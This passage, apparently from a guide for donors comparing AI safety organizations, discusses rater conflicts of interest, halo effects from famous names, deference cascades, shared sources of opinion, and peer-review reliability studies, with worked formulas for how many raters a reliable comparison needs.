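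Neither gap proves favoritism. The raters with ties may know that an AI company is about to adopt Cedar's method. The other insiders may understand better than the outsiders why the method matters. People also tend to work and make friends at organizations they already think are good, so a rater's high opinion may have come before the tie.

The donor can check some of this by asking the raters with ties for their reasons. Suppose they mention the AI company, the company confirms it, and the donor tells the insiders without ties. If those insiders then raise Cedar from 7.5 to 8.2 and leave Elm at 6.0, the news accounts for 0.7 of the one-point gap. The other 0.3 could be favor, or it could be knowledge that is hard to write down, such as how Cedar's director reacts when an experiment fails. If the insiders without ties don't change their score for Cedar, favor becomes more likely.

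Raters who know an organization well should know about its failures, so they should give some of the organizations they know lower scores than strangers do. If they score all of them higher, they are probably being generous, associating with unusually good organizations, or both. A donor can also ask raters for predictions, such as whether a company will adopt Cedar's method, and later check the predictions for both rejected and funded organizations, as Li did with applications.

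Those answers will come too late for the current decision, but the donor can already calculate the result with and without the conflicted raters. If Cedar gets the grant either way, the conflict makes little difference this time. If the grant depends on those raters' scores, the donor should find out which claims persuaded them and pay someone with no ties to Cedar to check those claims.

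## Keeping reputation and other raters' opinions out of the scores

Even a rater with no ties to a lab has usually heard of it, and often knows what other people in the field think of it. Those opinions can raise or lower the rater's score before the rater has read any of the lab's work. If ten raters have all picked up the same opinion, a donor who averages their scores will count that opinion ten times.

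### How much a famous name helps

Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics, wrote a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Before the paper was online, a journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) compares the responses of reviewers who saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or no name.

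| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |

The table covers 313 reviewers who agreed to review the paper without knowing who wrote it. They also rated it on six qualities. Smith's name raised the ratings on all six, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate, although every reviewer saw the same figures and tables. This is a halo effect, in which a general impression changes the scores for separate qualities.

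The experiment used only one paper, and few AI safety organizations differ in fame as much as Smith, who had about 54,000 citations, and Inoua, who had 42. The two names may also suggest different nationalities or ages, so fame may not explain the whole gap. Smith is a Nobel laureate, so reviewers could reasonably expect somewhat better work from him, but his record is a poor guide to whether a paper's figures are appropriate when reviewers can look at the figures themselves.

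Smith's name also affected who took part. Huber and colleagues named the author in some invitations. Of the people who replied to these, 39 percent agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith and 29 percent agreed when it named Inoua. Those who agreed after seeing Inoua's name were milder than reviewers who had accepted without seeing a name. A donor who names the organization in the invitation may therefore get more volunteers for famous labs and unusually friendly ones for unknown labs. It is better to recruit the raters first and assign the organizations afterward.

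Tomkins and colleagues (2017) ran a randomized trial with many papers at a data mining conference. Reviewers who could see authors' names were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies, according to *The present and future of peer review*. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (Shah, 2023) notes that other researchers have questioned the trial's design and methods, but studies in several other fields point to the same effect.

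Names could still make scores more accurate, since good researchers tend to keep doing good work. Pleskac and colleagues (2025) tested this with 530 conference abstracts. At least three reviewers scored each abstract with the names visible, and at least three others scored it without them. Boudreau describes the results in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*. Abstracts with more senior authors scored higher when reviewers saw the names. But neither group's scores predicted which of the accepted talks would be good. This is weak evidence, because the accepted talks had all scored well and so were hard to tell apart. The two groups were also about equally good at predicting which abstracts would lead to a publication, which is more informative because it covers all 530 abstracts.

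Hiding names doesn't make reviewers more careful. Editors of a medical journal planted eight errors in a paper and sent it to several hundred reviewers. Those who replied found about two errors on average, whether or not they saw the authors' names. A donor can hide names to remove the advantage of being famous, but needs other methods to catch mistakes.

### When a donor can hide the name

Reviewers often guess who wrote a paper. In an economics experiment that Boudreau describes, they were right about 46 percent of the time. At the medical journal, 26 percent of reviewers who hadn't seen the names identified the authors. At three computer science conferences studied in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017), 44 to 75 percent of papers had no reviewer who correctly guessed even one author. Reviewers who considered themselves experts guessed more often, but their guesses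 were no more likely to be right.

Language models may make it easier to guess who wrote an anonymized paper. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave a model a paper's title and abstract and asked which of five researchers in the same field had written it. The model put the true author first 42 percent of the time, about twice the 20 percent expected from random guessing. Twenty human researchers scored 11 percent on the same kind of task, which is a poor benchmark because it is worse than chance. The best models available in 2026 might do better, since they were well ahead of those tested, but a real rater would have to come up with the five candidates.

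AI safety is a small field, so many raters would recognize an established lab from one paragraph about its work. A donor can still hide the names on smaller pieces of work, such as an experiment by a new group, a policy memo, or a research sample from a training program's graduate. Unknown people like Inoua have the most to gain from hiding names, and their work is the hardest to recognize.

If raters need to know who is involved, the donor can withhold the name until after they score the work. At a theoretical computer science conference in 2023, reviewers submitted their reviews without seeing the authors' names, then saw the names and could revise their reviews. Shah found that they changed the overall score in 32 of the 451 reviews he analyzed, or 7.1 percent. The changes had almost no relation to how highly ranked the authors' institutions were. Reviewers may have been reluctant to revise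 a score they had already submitted, particularly since they knew that someone would analyze the changes. This reluctance is useful to a donor because it helps preserve the score that the rater gave without knowing the name.

The conference's form also asked reviewers whether they knew who the authors were, had a reasonable guess, or had no idea. A donor can ask the same question and compare the answers with the scores. Someone other than the raters has to check for conflicts of interest beforehand, because raters can't declare a tie to people whose names they haven't seen.

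### Looking for a halo in the scores

When the lab's name can't be hidden, a halo effect may still be visible in the scores. Suppose a rater scores ten labs out of 10 on technical quality, relevance to risk, likelihood of success and what more money would add. The most famous lab gets 9, 9, 8 and 9, an unknown one gets 4, 5, 4 and 4, and the other eight get similarly even scores. Real organizations are rarely so consistent, since a lab can do excellent work and have little use for more money. The rater has probably scored a general opinion of each lab four times, so a donor who averages the four scores learns only that opinion.

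Similar scores across questions for a single lab are much weaker evidence that reputation influenced the raters, since a strong team both improves the work and makes success more likely. The donor can include a question that fame shouldn't affect, such as how clearly the two-page budget explains what the money is for. If the famous lab gets 9 for a vague budget, its other scores are suspect too. The donor can also ask raters to answer one question for all ten labs before moving on to the next question. A rater comparing ten labs on relevance is less likely to be thinking about the 9 they gave one of them for quality.

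### How a whole panel can follow two people

Raters can also pick up opinions from one another. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how sensible people can end up agreeing on the wrong answer this way.

Suppose a donor asks raters, one at a time, whether to fund a lab. At the start, funding and rejecting the lab are equally likely to be right. Each rater forms a private view, which is right 70 percent of the time, and then hears the earlier recommendations but not the reasons for them. In this example, the lab deserves the money.

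The first rater recommends whatever their private view favors. The second makes the same recommendation if their own private view agrees with it. If it disagrees, the two views are equally strong and cancel out, so the second rater chooses at random.

| First two recommendations | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both say fund | 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 59.5% |
| Both say reject | 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 19.5% |
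| They differ | The remainder | 21% |

Suppose the first two raters both say reject, and the third privately likes the lab. The third rater's view cancels out one rejection, but the other is still some evidence against the lab, so the third rater also says reject. The third rater would have said this whatever their private view was, so the fourth learns nothing new from it and also says reject. Everyone after that does the same, and the donor never learns their private views. This is called a deference cascade. If the first two recommendations differ, they cancel out and the third rater is in the same position as the first.

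The group therefore settles on the wrong answer in 19.5 / (19.5 + 59.5), or about 25 percent, of sequences. If eleven raters instead gave their views privately and the donor followed the majority, the result would be wrong about 8 percent of the time, because at least six raters would have to be mistaken. One rater alone would be wrong 30 percent of the time, so adding ten who speak in turn lowers the error rate by only about 5 percentage points.

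Agreement is also much less informative when raters speak in turn. All eleven agree whenever the first two do, which happens 79 percent of the time, and about a quarter of those unanimous panels are wrong. Eleven independent raters would all agree only about 2 percent of the time, but only about one in 11,000 of those unanimous panels would be wrong. A donor who sees eleven identical recommendations therefore needs to know whether the raters reached them independently.

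If raters trusted their own view in a tie instead of tossing a coin, the 25 percent figure would fall to about 16 percent, still twice the figure for independent raters. Actual raters also give reasons, and some know far more than others. A rater with much better information may disagree with everyone who spoke earlier, which can lead later raters to use their own views again.

### What experts do when they see other scores

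Experts move toward other people's scores, though less reliably than the raters in the model. For *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 medical school faculty to review 47 short research proposals. After giving each proposal an overall score from 1 to 8, most reviewers saw a range such as "2-5" that the researchers had made up but presented as other reviewers' scores. The range therefore contained no information about the proposal.

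Reviewers changed their own score in 47 percent of these reviews, usually by one point and almost always toward the invented scores. In a control group, reviewers saw only their own scores again, and none changed them. One point can matter when few proposals win. Teplitskiy and colleagues calculated that only about a third of the winners would have kept their places under the revised scores, though the actual awards used the original ones.

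Although the reviewers were anonymous to one another, the most highly cited ones changed their scores less often than others did, and women changed theirs more often than men. Neither difference seems to reflect better judgment. Men's and women's scores were about equally close to the average of the other real reviewers' scores, and highly cited reviewers' scores were no closer to it than anyone else's. That average is only a rough guide to the truth, but the result suggests that prestigious raters gain influence over a panel just by changing their scores less often.

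Lane and colleagues (2022) combined the data from this competition with data from a second one, so their paper is not a fully independent confirmation. Reviewers moved their scores away from the invented ones in only two of the 761 reviews analyzed. They lowered their scores by 0.75 points on average after seeing lower ones, but raised them by only 0.43 after seeing higher ones. Lane and colleagues concluded that sharing scores could harm unusual proposals, which tend to have obvious weaknesses.

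Boudreau is skeptical because a reviewer who has already given a high score has little room to raise it. Among reviewers who began between 4 and 6, the average changes were nearly equal, at 0.62 down and 0.56 up. Teplitskiy and colleagues' results at the ends of the scale support the worry a little more, since reviewers lowered 64 percent of very high scores but raised only 24 percent of very low ones. A hostile rater may therefore be harder to sway than an enthusiastic one.

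Both papers show more clearly that reviewers moved their scores toward the invented ones without learning anything about the proposals. A donor who saw only the revised scores would have mistaken the effect of the invented scores for evidence about the proposals.

Real discussion might do better, because raters can share facts as well as numbers. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) tested this by having two separate panels judge the same 65 grant proposals for the Academy of Finland. In each panel, two reviewers scored a proposal alone before the whole panel discussed it and agreed on a score. The two panels' final scores agreed no more closely than the averages of their reviewers' original scores. Discussion may still have made the scores more accurate, but the study provides no evidence that it did.

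### Raters who rely on the same sources

Raters who never meet can still share an opinion because they got it from the same person. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) worried about this happening with timelines, or forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. Clarke suspected people were treating one another's forecasts as independent when they all came from perhaps ten people.

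Clarke then surveyed users of two internet forums where people discuss AI risk, asking whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on timelines. The 91 respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher who had written a long report on the subject. Each of these two answers was at least twice as common as any other. The next most common answers included the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and three people from the MIRI review: Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky. In one analysis, Clarke counted Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky as a single Open Philanthropy cluster because their views depended on similar assumptions.

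The respondents volunteered and weren't a representative sample, so the survey can't show how often AI safety experts defer, especially several years later. The survey may also have made people look more independent than they were. One reader suspected that some had claimed to have their own view because it is "cool" to have one. Another admitted that Cotra and Kokotajlo's numbers had largely shaped even their own view.

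Raters' AI timelines affect how they rate organizations. MIRI's reviewers thought its research was unlikely to help if powerful AI came from deep learning within 20 years. If twenty raters take their timelines from Cotra and she is wrong, all twenty will misjudge slow research agendas in the same direction.

A standard formula shows how much such shared errors cost. Suppose each rater's error has variance σ² (the average squared size of the error), and the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ. The average of n scores then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. For independent raters it would be σ² divided by the number of raters. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent raters who would be just as accurate:

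> Effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 count as 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about three, independent raters. Adding more of them hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. Five raters from separate circles, whose errors have a correlation of 0.1, count as about 3.6, which is more than a hundred raters who all rely on the same sources and have a correlation of 0.3.

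The formula uses the correlation between errors, which differs from the correlation between scores. If some labs are better than others, good raters' scores will rise and fall together. Donors can't observe the errors because they don't know the right scores, so they have to guess ρ. They can make a better guess by asking the raters which people's work or opinions they relied on.

A rater who wants to be accurate should therefore pay extra attention to people from other fields, whose mistakes are less likely to match their own. The reviewers Teplitskiy and colleagues studied didn't do this. They changed their scores in 46 percent of reviews when told that the invented scores came from another field, and in 48 percent when told that the scores came from their own.

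### When donors count a grant as another opinion

Donors also learn from one another's grants, and this can make a small amount of evidence look like a lot. Suppose two independent experts, each right 70 percent of the time, tell a large funder that a lab is good. Anyone who started out undecided should now be about 84 percent sure. The funder gives the lab $5 million on their advice. Another donor asks the same two experts, counts the grant as a third favorable opinion and becomes 93 percent sure. If this donor also gives, the next one to consult the experts may count two grants and reach 97 percent, even though the only evidence is still the opinions of the two experts.

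A grant can be new evidence if the funder investigated for itself, but the dollar amount is a poor summary of the findings. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 partly for reasons unrelated to the reviewers' opinions of its research. The lack of a grant may only mean the funder was short of staff time. A donor who wants to use another funder's judgment should ask which experts it consulted and what it learned that the donor didn't already know.

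Early grants can also affect an organization's later record. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared early-career researchers who scored just above and just below the cutoff for a Dutch grant. Reviewers had rated the two groups almost identically, but over the next eight years the winners received more than twice as much research funding. Part of the gap arose because those who missed out applied for less funding afterward, so it doesn't necessarily show that the first grant swayed later reviewers.

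Similarly, one of two equally promising AI safety groups could narrowly win a grant, hire three researchers and publish eight papers, while the other narrowly loses and publishes two. A rater who compares their records three years later is partly scoring the original grant decision. To reduce this problem, the donor can show raters how much money each group had and ask what the group achieved with that money.

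### When raters should defer

Raters should still listen to one another. Misha Teplitskiy told Times Higher Education (*Reviewers change their mind after hearing from 'peers'*) that taking other opinions into account is generally good, especially when they come from serious experts. He was more concerned that some groups did so more than others. A rater who has skimmed one paper should listen to someone who has spent 100 hours on the agenda, as Daniel Dewey did with MIRI's.

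A track record is also evidence, particularly about what an organization will do with future money. Shah lists similar arguments for showing reviewers who wrote a paper. A reviewer may reasonably trust a complicated proof more if its author has a history of correct proofs, and check work more closely if its author has a history of bad science. The donor can ask about the track record in a separate question, so that raters have less reason to let it affect their other answers.

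Deference becomes a problem when the donor doesn't know about it. If nine raters defer to one expert and say so, the donor can count that expert's opinion once and use the nine raters for questions they have studied themselves. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* includes sample wording for this. In one example, the speaker adopts Cotra's timelines because she seems to have thought about the question more than anyone else. A donor learns far more from that than from an unexplained forecast of 2040.

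### Private scores first, then reasons, then revisions

The following procedure keeps most of the benefits of discussion without losing the raters' original views.

1. **Collect private scores.** Every rater submits scores and written reasons before seeing anyone else's. The donor gives them facts about the organization but no opinions, and doesn't mention who else has funded it. Raters also list the people they deferred to and anyone they have already discussed the organization with.
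2. **Share the reasons.** The donor circulates the reasons without names or scores, so that raters respond to the arguments and not to whoever made them. Somebody checks any factual claim that could change the result.
3. **Allow revisions.** Raters revise their scores privately and explain what changed their minds. They are free to change nothing.
4. **Keep both rounds.** The donor records each rater's original and revised scores, along with the explanation for any change.

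Most of these steps add little work, since raters should be writing down their reasons anyway. A donor who wants a live discussion can hold it after the reasons have been shared, as long as all raters submit private scores beforehand and revise them privately afterward.

Keeping the scores and explanations from both rounds helps the donor see where any agreement came from, which Sempere couldn't tell after his researchers' discussion. Suppose five raters give a lab an average of 6.4 at first and 5.0 after revision. If three of them lowered their scores because they read that the only company using the lab's method has dropped it, the donor can call the company and, if the claim is true, should use the 5.0. If the three write only that they seem to have been more generous than everyone else, the donor should use the 6.4, because nobody has learned anything new about the lab.

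## How many raters a reliable comparison needs

Raters who work alone and ignore reputation will still give the same lab different scores. Suppose three people give one lab an average of 6.8 out of 10 and another an average of 6.2. The first lab may be better, but three other people might have ranked them the other way round. The chance of that depends on how much the labs differ in quality and how much raters disagree about the same lab. No AI safety funder appears to have measured these differences, but researchers have measured them many times for grant applications and conference papers.

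### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated. If differences between labs contribute a variance of 1 and differences between raters of the same lab contribute 4, the intraclass correlation is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. The intraclass correlation is also the correlation to expect between two raters' scores for the same labs.

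A "real" difference here is one that raters in general would agree on, even if they are all mistaken, like the people who judged used cars by their paint.

Averaging k independent raters divides the variance of their errors by k but leaves the differences between labs the same size. If r is the reliability of a single rater, this leads to the Spearman-Brown formula:

> Reliability of the average of k raters = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

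At a single-rater reliability of 0.2, three raters reach (3 × 0.2) / (1 + 2 × 0.2), or 0.43.

| Raters | If one rater's reliability is 0.1 | If it is 0.2 | If it is 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

A reliability of 0.43 means that if two separate panels of three scored the same labs, their averages would correlate at only about 0.43. Reaching 0.75, which researchers often call "good", takes 3(1 − r) / r raters, or twelve when r is 0.2. The first few added raters help the most. Going from one to three raises reliability by 0.23, while going from ten to sixteen raises it by 0.09. These figures hold only if the raters' errors are unrelated, so a panel whose members all rely on the same few people is less reliable than an independent panel of the same size.

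### Evidence from research grants

A single review of a grant application realistically has a reliability of about 0.2. The largest study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and could use about 89,000 of them. Reviewers scored each application from 1 to 7. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the funders, so they would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75. They had between three and five on average, which gave them 0.50 to 0.65.

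Results from the Australian Research Council are similar. In *A multilevel cross-classified modelling approach to peer review of grant proposals*, Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond found a single-rater reliability of 0.21 for 687 proposals in the social sciences and humanities and 0.19 for 1,644 in science. In *Improving the peer-review process for grant applications*, quoted by Hesselberg and colleagues, the same researchers later called low agreement among reviewers the "most basic, broadly supported, and damning criticism" of grant review.

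Reliability looks even lower for NIH grants. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals with the applicants' names replaced by invented ones. Each scientist reviewed three proposals, and each proposal had about 26 reviewers, far more than usual, which allowed the researchers to estimate the reliability of smaller panels. The overall score, which matters most in funding decisions, would have a reliability of 0.2 with three reviewers and 0.5 with twelve. These figures imply a reliability of about 0.08 for a single reviewer.

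The most extreme disagreement comes from an experiment that copied the NIH's review procedure. Its 43 reviewers scored 25 applications to the agency and showed no agreement in either their scores or their written comments. They also didn't agree on how to turn a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed.

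NIH panels discuss applications before settling on final scores. *Your comments are meaner than your score*, by Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, tested whether discussion improves agreement in a closely related experiment with 42 experienced reviewers in four mock panels. The panels drew on the same pool of 25 applications. Three members of a panel scored each application beforehand, and the panel then discussed the half with the better scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, agreement among the three reviewers within a panel rose from an average of 0.09 before discussion to 0.55 afterward, while agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to about 0.10.

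For example, two of the panels initially gave one application the same average score, 3.0 on a scale where 1 is best. In one panel, all three reviewers had settled on a 4 when the chair remarked that they had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very good score. All three changed to 5. The other panel kept its 3. Each panel had worked out its own idea of what the numbers meant, and its members then agreed with one another.

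Only 12 applications were discussed in more than one panel, so this is weak evidence that discussion increases disagreement between panels. It is better evidence that agreement within a panel is a poor predictor of whether another panel would agree. A donor who wants to estimate reliability should use the scores raters gave privately before any discussion.

### Why strong applications produce low agreement

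The NIH figures are very low partly because the experiments used mostly strong applications. All 48 in the study by Forscher and colleagues eventually won funding, though half needed a revision first. The intraclass correlation compares differences between applications with differences between reviewers. If the applications are all about equally good, the correlation will be low even if the reviewers are careful, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

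Suppose five labs have real merits of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 out of 10, which have a variance of 8. If the raters' errors also have a variance of 8, the intraclass correlation is 8 / (8 + 8), or 0.50. Then suppose a donor asks the same raters about only the best two labs, with merits of 7 and 9. The variance between labs is now 1, and the intraclass correlation is 1 / (1 + 8), or 0.11. The raters are as accurate as before, but their task is harder because the labs' merits are closer together.

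Data covering the full range of applications support this explanation. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications, a single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.34, which implies 0.61 for the average of three reviewers. In 72 applications to a smaller biomedical program, the figures were 0.37 and 0.64. When an analysis of the same NIH scores kept only the top two-thirds or so of the applications, the estimate fell to zero. An estimate of zero among strong applications therefore doesn't show that grant review is arbitrary. With only two or three reviewers per application, the usual estimation method can also return zero when the true reliability is somewhat higher.

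This reply is mostly right, but the drop to zero exaggerates the effect. The analysis sorted the applications by the same scores whose agreement it then measured, and some at the top were there by luck. If three separate reviewers had picked the best 18 percent, roughly the share that NIH funds, single-rater reliability should fall from 0.34 to about 0.2, assuming that quality and errors both follow a bell curve. The experiment with 43 reviewers had a confidence interval of 0 to 0.14, so range restriction probably explains much of its result, but perhaps not all.

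Range restriction also means that reviewers can give similar scores and still have low reliability. At the Foundation Dam, one of the four Norwegian funders, reviewers were on average only 0.54 points away from an application's mean score, compared with one point at the Kavli Trust. Yet the Foundation Dam had the lower reliability, 0.18 against 0.26, because nearly all its applications got similar scores, so even a half-point difference between reviewers could change which application ranked higher. The same may be true of the EU's Marie Curie research grants, where *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement between reviewers and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason.

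### Conferences that reviewed papers twice

The most direct evidence comes from machine learning, where NeurIPS, one of the main conferences, has twice sent a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014, the committees made different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26 percent (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In 2021, they disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 percent, although the conference had grown more than fivefold (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

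The two committees disagreed on 23 percent of the papers. Each accepted about 23 percent, and if both had picked that many at random, they would have disagreed on only 35 percent. Among the papers that one committee accepted in 2021, the other rejected about half.

Some of these disagreements were close calls. The rate falls from 23 to 16 percent if decisions that a committee had marked as borderline don't count as disagreements. But on 24 papers, two unanimous committees reached opposite decisions, so agreement among all three members of a panel is weaker evidence for a donor than it might seem.

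The committees did worst at picking the very best papers. One chose 29 for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. These choices also involve taste, such as whether a paper will interest a broad audience, but *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found a similar pattern in grant applications. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund for about 81 percent of the weaker applications but only about 34 percent of the top-scoring ones. Chance explains some of that gap, because two people who each pick a few winners at random will rarely pick the same ones. Still, a small panel is safer for rejecting weak candidates than for ranking strong ones.

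The average scores from the two committees correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and at about 0.58 in 2021. The 2021 correlation was nearly the same for the first reviews as for the final scores, so discussion again did little to bring the separate groups into agreement. With three reviewers per paper, applying the Spearman-Brown formula to these correlations gives a reliability of about 0.3 for a single reviewer.

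Cortes and Lawrence arrived at a higher figure. They modeled each 2014 score as the sum of a quality that all reviewers see, the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. Once they removed harshness, about half of the remaining variance was shared, which they considered consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between committees. But if the reliability of one reviewer is a half, the average scores from two groups of three reviewers should correlate at 0.75. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced one another, which would make their opinions look more widely shared than they were.

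Newer work gives similar numbers. *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review* (Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) found that two reviewers' scores for the same paper correlated at 0.36 at ICLR 2023, another large machine learning conference. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) draws on reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one set of reviews favored one of two papers, reviews by other people favored the same paper 61 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. If scores follow a bell curve, 61 percent corresponds to a single-rater reliability of about 0.34.

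*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates from the public scores of 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 that a second committee would have decided differently on 20 to 25 percent of papers. Nobody has repeated ICLR's reviews to check this, but Huang tested the method on the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. Assuming four reviewers per paper, it predicted 21.9 percent for papers that had reached a decision. The real figure was 26.6 percent, so the ICLR estimates may be a little low.

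The table below compares the main results. The number of raters comes from the Spearman-Brown formula.

| What people rated | Reliability of one rater | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 48 NIH proposals that eventually won funding | 0.08 | 36 |
| Australian Research Council proposals | 0.19 to 0.21 | 12 to 13 |
| Applications to four Norwegian funders | 0.18 to 0.29 | 8 to 14 |
| NIH applications of all qualities | 0.34 | 6 |
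| ICLR papers, 2023 | 0.36 | 6 |

### Getting more from each rater

Few donors can find a dozen raters, so it helps to know why reviewers differ. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined each criticism in the NeurIPS 2021 reviews and found that only about a third of the points a reviewer raised also came up in the other committee. They estimated that one reviewer mentions about 6 percent of the issues that a long series of reviewers would eventually raise. Reviewers may give different scores largely because they have noticed different things. Liu and colleagues also point out that Cole, Cole and Simon had repeated the review of grant proposals by 1981 and found that the outcome depended on which reviewers happened to be chosen.

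The papers clearly contradicted 18 percent of the reviewers' criticisms that could be checked against them. A language model made these judgments using the final version of each paper. The true share of mistaken criticisms is probably lower, because the authors may have fixed some of the problems after the review.

Liu and colleagues proposed giving all the reviewers of a paper the same checklist, filled in by a language model. In a small trial with 20 people, the checklist cut the error in their rankings of papers by about half, measured against the order from the 2021 conference. In simulations where language models also acted as the reviewers, a checklist reduced the error of a three-person committee by 58 percent on NeurIPS papers and 21 percent on ICLR papers. These results are early, and a shared checklist can lead every reviewer to neglect whatever it leaves out. A donor comparing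 AI safety organizations could write a short list of factual questions, such as whether any developer uses an organization's methods, and give every rater the same answers.

Fewer raters can also be enough if they read more carefully. Zahorodnii and colleagues compared ICLR, where reviewers read full papers, with a neuroscience conference where they read short abstracts. The correlation between two reviewers' scores at the neuroscience conference was only 0.16. With an average of nine reviews per abstract, its reliability was about 0.64, slightly below the 0.68 that ICLR got from an average of 3.8 reviews per paper. The two conferences differ in other ways, but a donor with a fixed budget may do as well with four people who read the full work as with nine who read only a summary.

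Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that correcting for each reviewer's usual harshness or leniency would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5 percent. Most of the disagreement came from how a particular reviewer saw a particular application. Reviewers who had to assess an application in depth disagreed about 6 percent less than ordinary panel members. Specialists disagreed about 15 percent more, though they may have had the most complicated applications.

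Australia's main research funder tried an approach that seems more promising, in which a few senior academics each read every proposal in their subfield. The funder normally used thousands of assessors who each read only one or a few proposals. Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond (2006) report in *A new reader trial approach to peer review in funding research grants* that the reliability of scores rose from 0.475 to 0.643 for the research project and from 0.572 to 0.881 for the researcher. The trial covered only psychology and education, while the comparison scores came from the whole program a year earlier, so some of the improvement may have other causes. Donors could still copy this design easily, because few of them compare more than a dozen or two organizations at once.

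### What carries over to AI safety organizations

Sempere's experiments come closest to a reliability study of AI safety funding, but they involved only six friends and colleagues judging nine grants, which is too few to estimate reliability usefully. A donor has to take a reliability figure from science and adjust it.

One reason to adjust the reliability estimate upward is that AI safety organizations probably differ more than applications to a single grant program. Sempere's researchers thought the most valuable document they rated was worth millions of times the least valuable. If organizations vary even a fraction as much, raters should be able to tell the best from the worst fairly easily. Another reason is that raters know an organization from years of its work, not just one proposal.

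Their agreement may be partly about reputation, though. In the study by Forscher and colleagues, reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, perhaps because anyone can count publications and past grants. They agreed much less about the significance of the research, for which reaching a reliability of even 0.5 would take 17 to 21 reviewers. In a smaller study of research awards from an international society of orthopedic surgeons, *Assessing the Reliability of the SICOT Orthopaedic Research Award Selection Process*, the eight raters also agreed more about methodology than about clinical relevance, although the difference could be chance. A donor should therefore expect judgments about relevance to AI risk to be noisier than judgments about technical quality, and should recruit more raters for them.

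Reliability falls further once a donor has a shortlist, because the remaining organizations differ less from one another (range restriction). The Alignment Project's expert reviewers, for example, compared only applicants that had passed its first screening. Most donors do something similar when they ask only about organizations they have heard good things about. The raters may deserve a lot of trust on whether an organization belongs on the list, but much less on whether it should rank third or sixth.

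A reasonable guess for the reliability of one rater's score is 0.2 to 0.35. Open Philanthropy had at most two external reviewers for each of MIRI's papers. The average of two scores would have a reliability of 0.33 to 0.52, so different reviewers could easily have changed a paper's ranking. The average of six scores would reach 0.60 to 0.76 if the raters scored independently. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Main Track had six people in 2025.

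A donor can calculate the intraclass correlation from its own raters' private scores, but the estimate probably won't be precise. Even with 72 applications and three reviewers each, the biomedical program's estimate of 0.37 had a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.52. With ten organizations, the interval would usually be much wider.

### Separating two similar organizations

Donors more often have to choose between two organizations that both look good than rank a whole field. Suppose the two differ in real merit by half of the standard deviation among all the organizations the donor might fund. If merit follows a bell curve, this is the difference between an organization in the middle of the field and one that is better than 69 percent of it.

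The same k raters score both organizations, and the donor picks the one with the higher average. Each average contains an error with a variance of σ² / k, where σ² is the variance of one rater's errors, so the difference between the averages has an error variance of 2σ² / k. For the better organization to come out ahead with a given probability, the real gap has to be z times the standard deviation of that error. The value of z is 0.84 for a probability of 80 percent, 1.28 for 90 percent and 1.64 for 95 percent. Since σ² is (1 − r) / r times the variance of merit, the number of raters works out as:

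> k = 8z²(1 − r) / r

| Reliability of one rater | Raters needed to be right 80% of the time | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23 | 53 | 87 |
| 0.35 | 11 | 25 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 14 | 22 |

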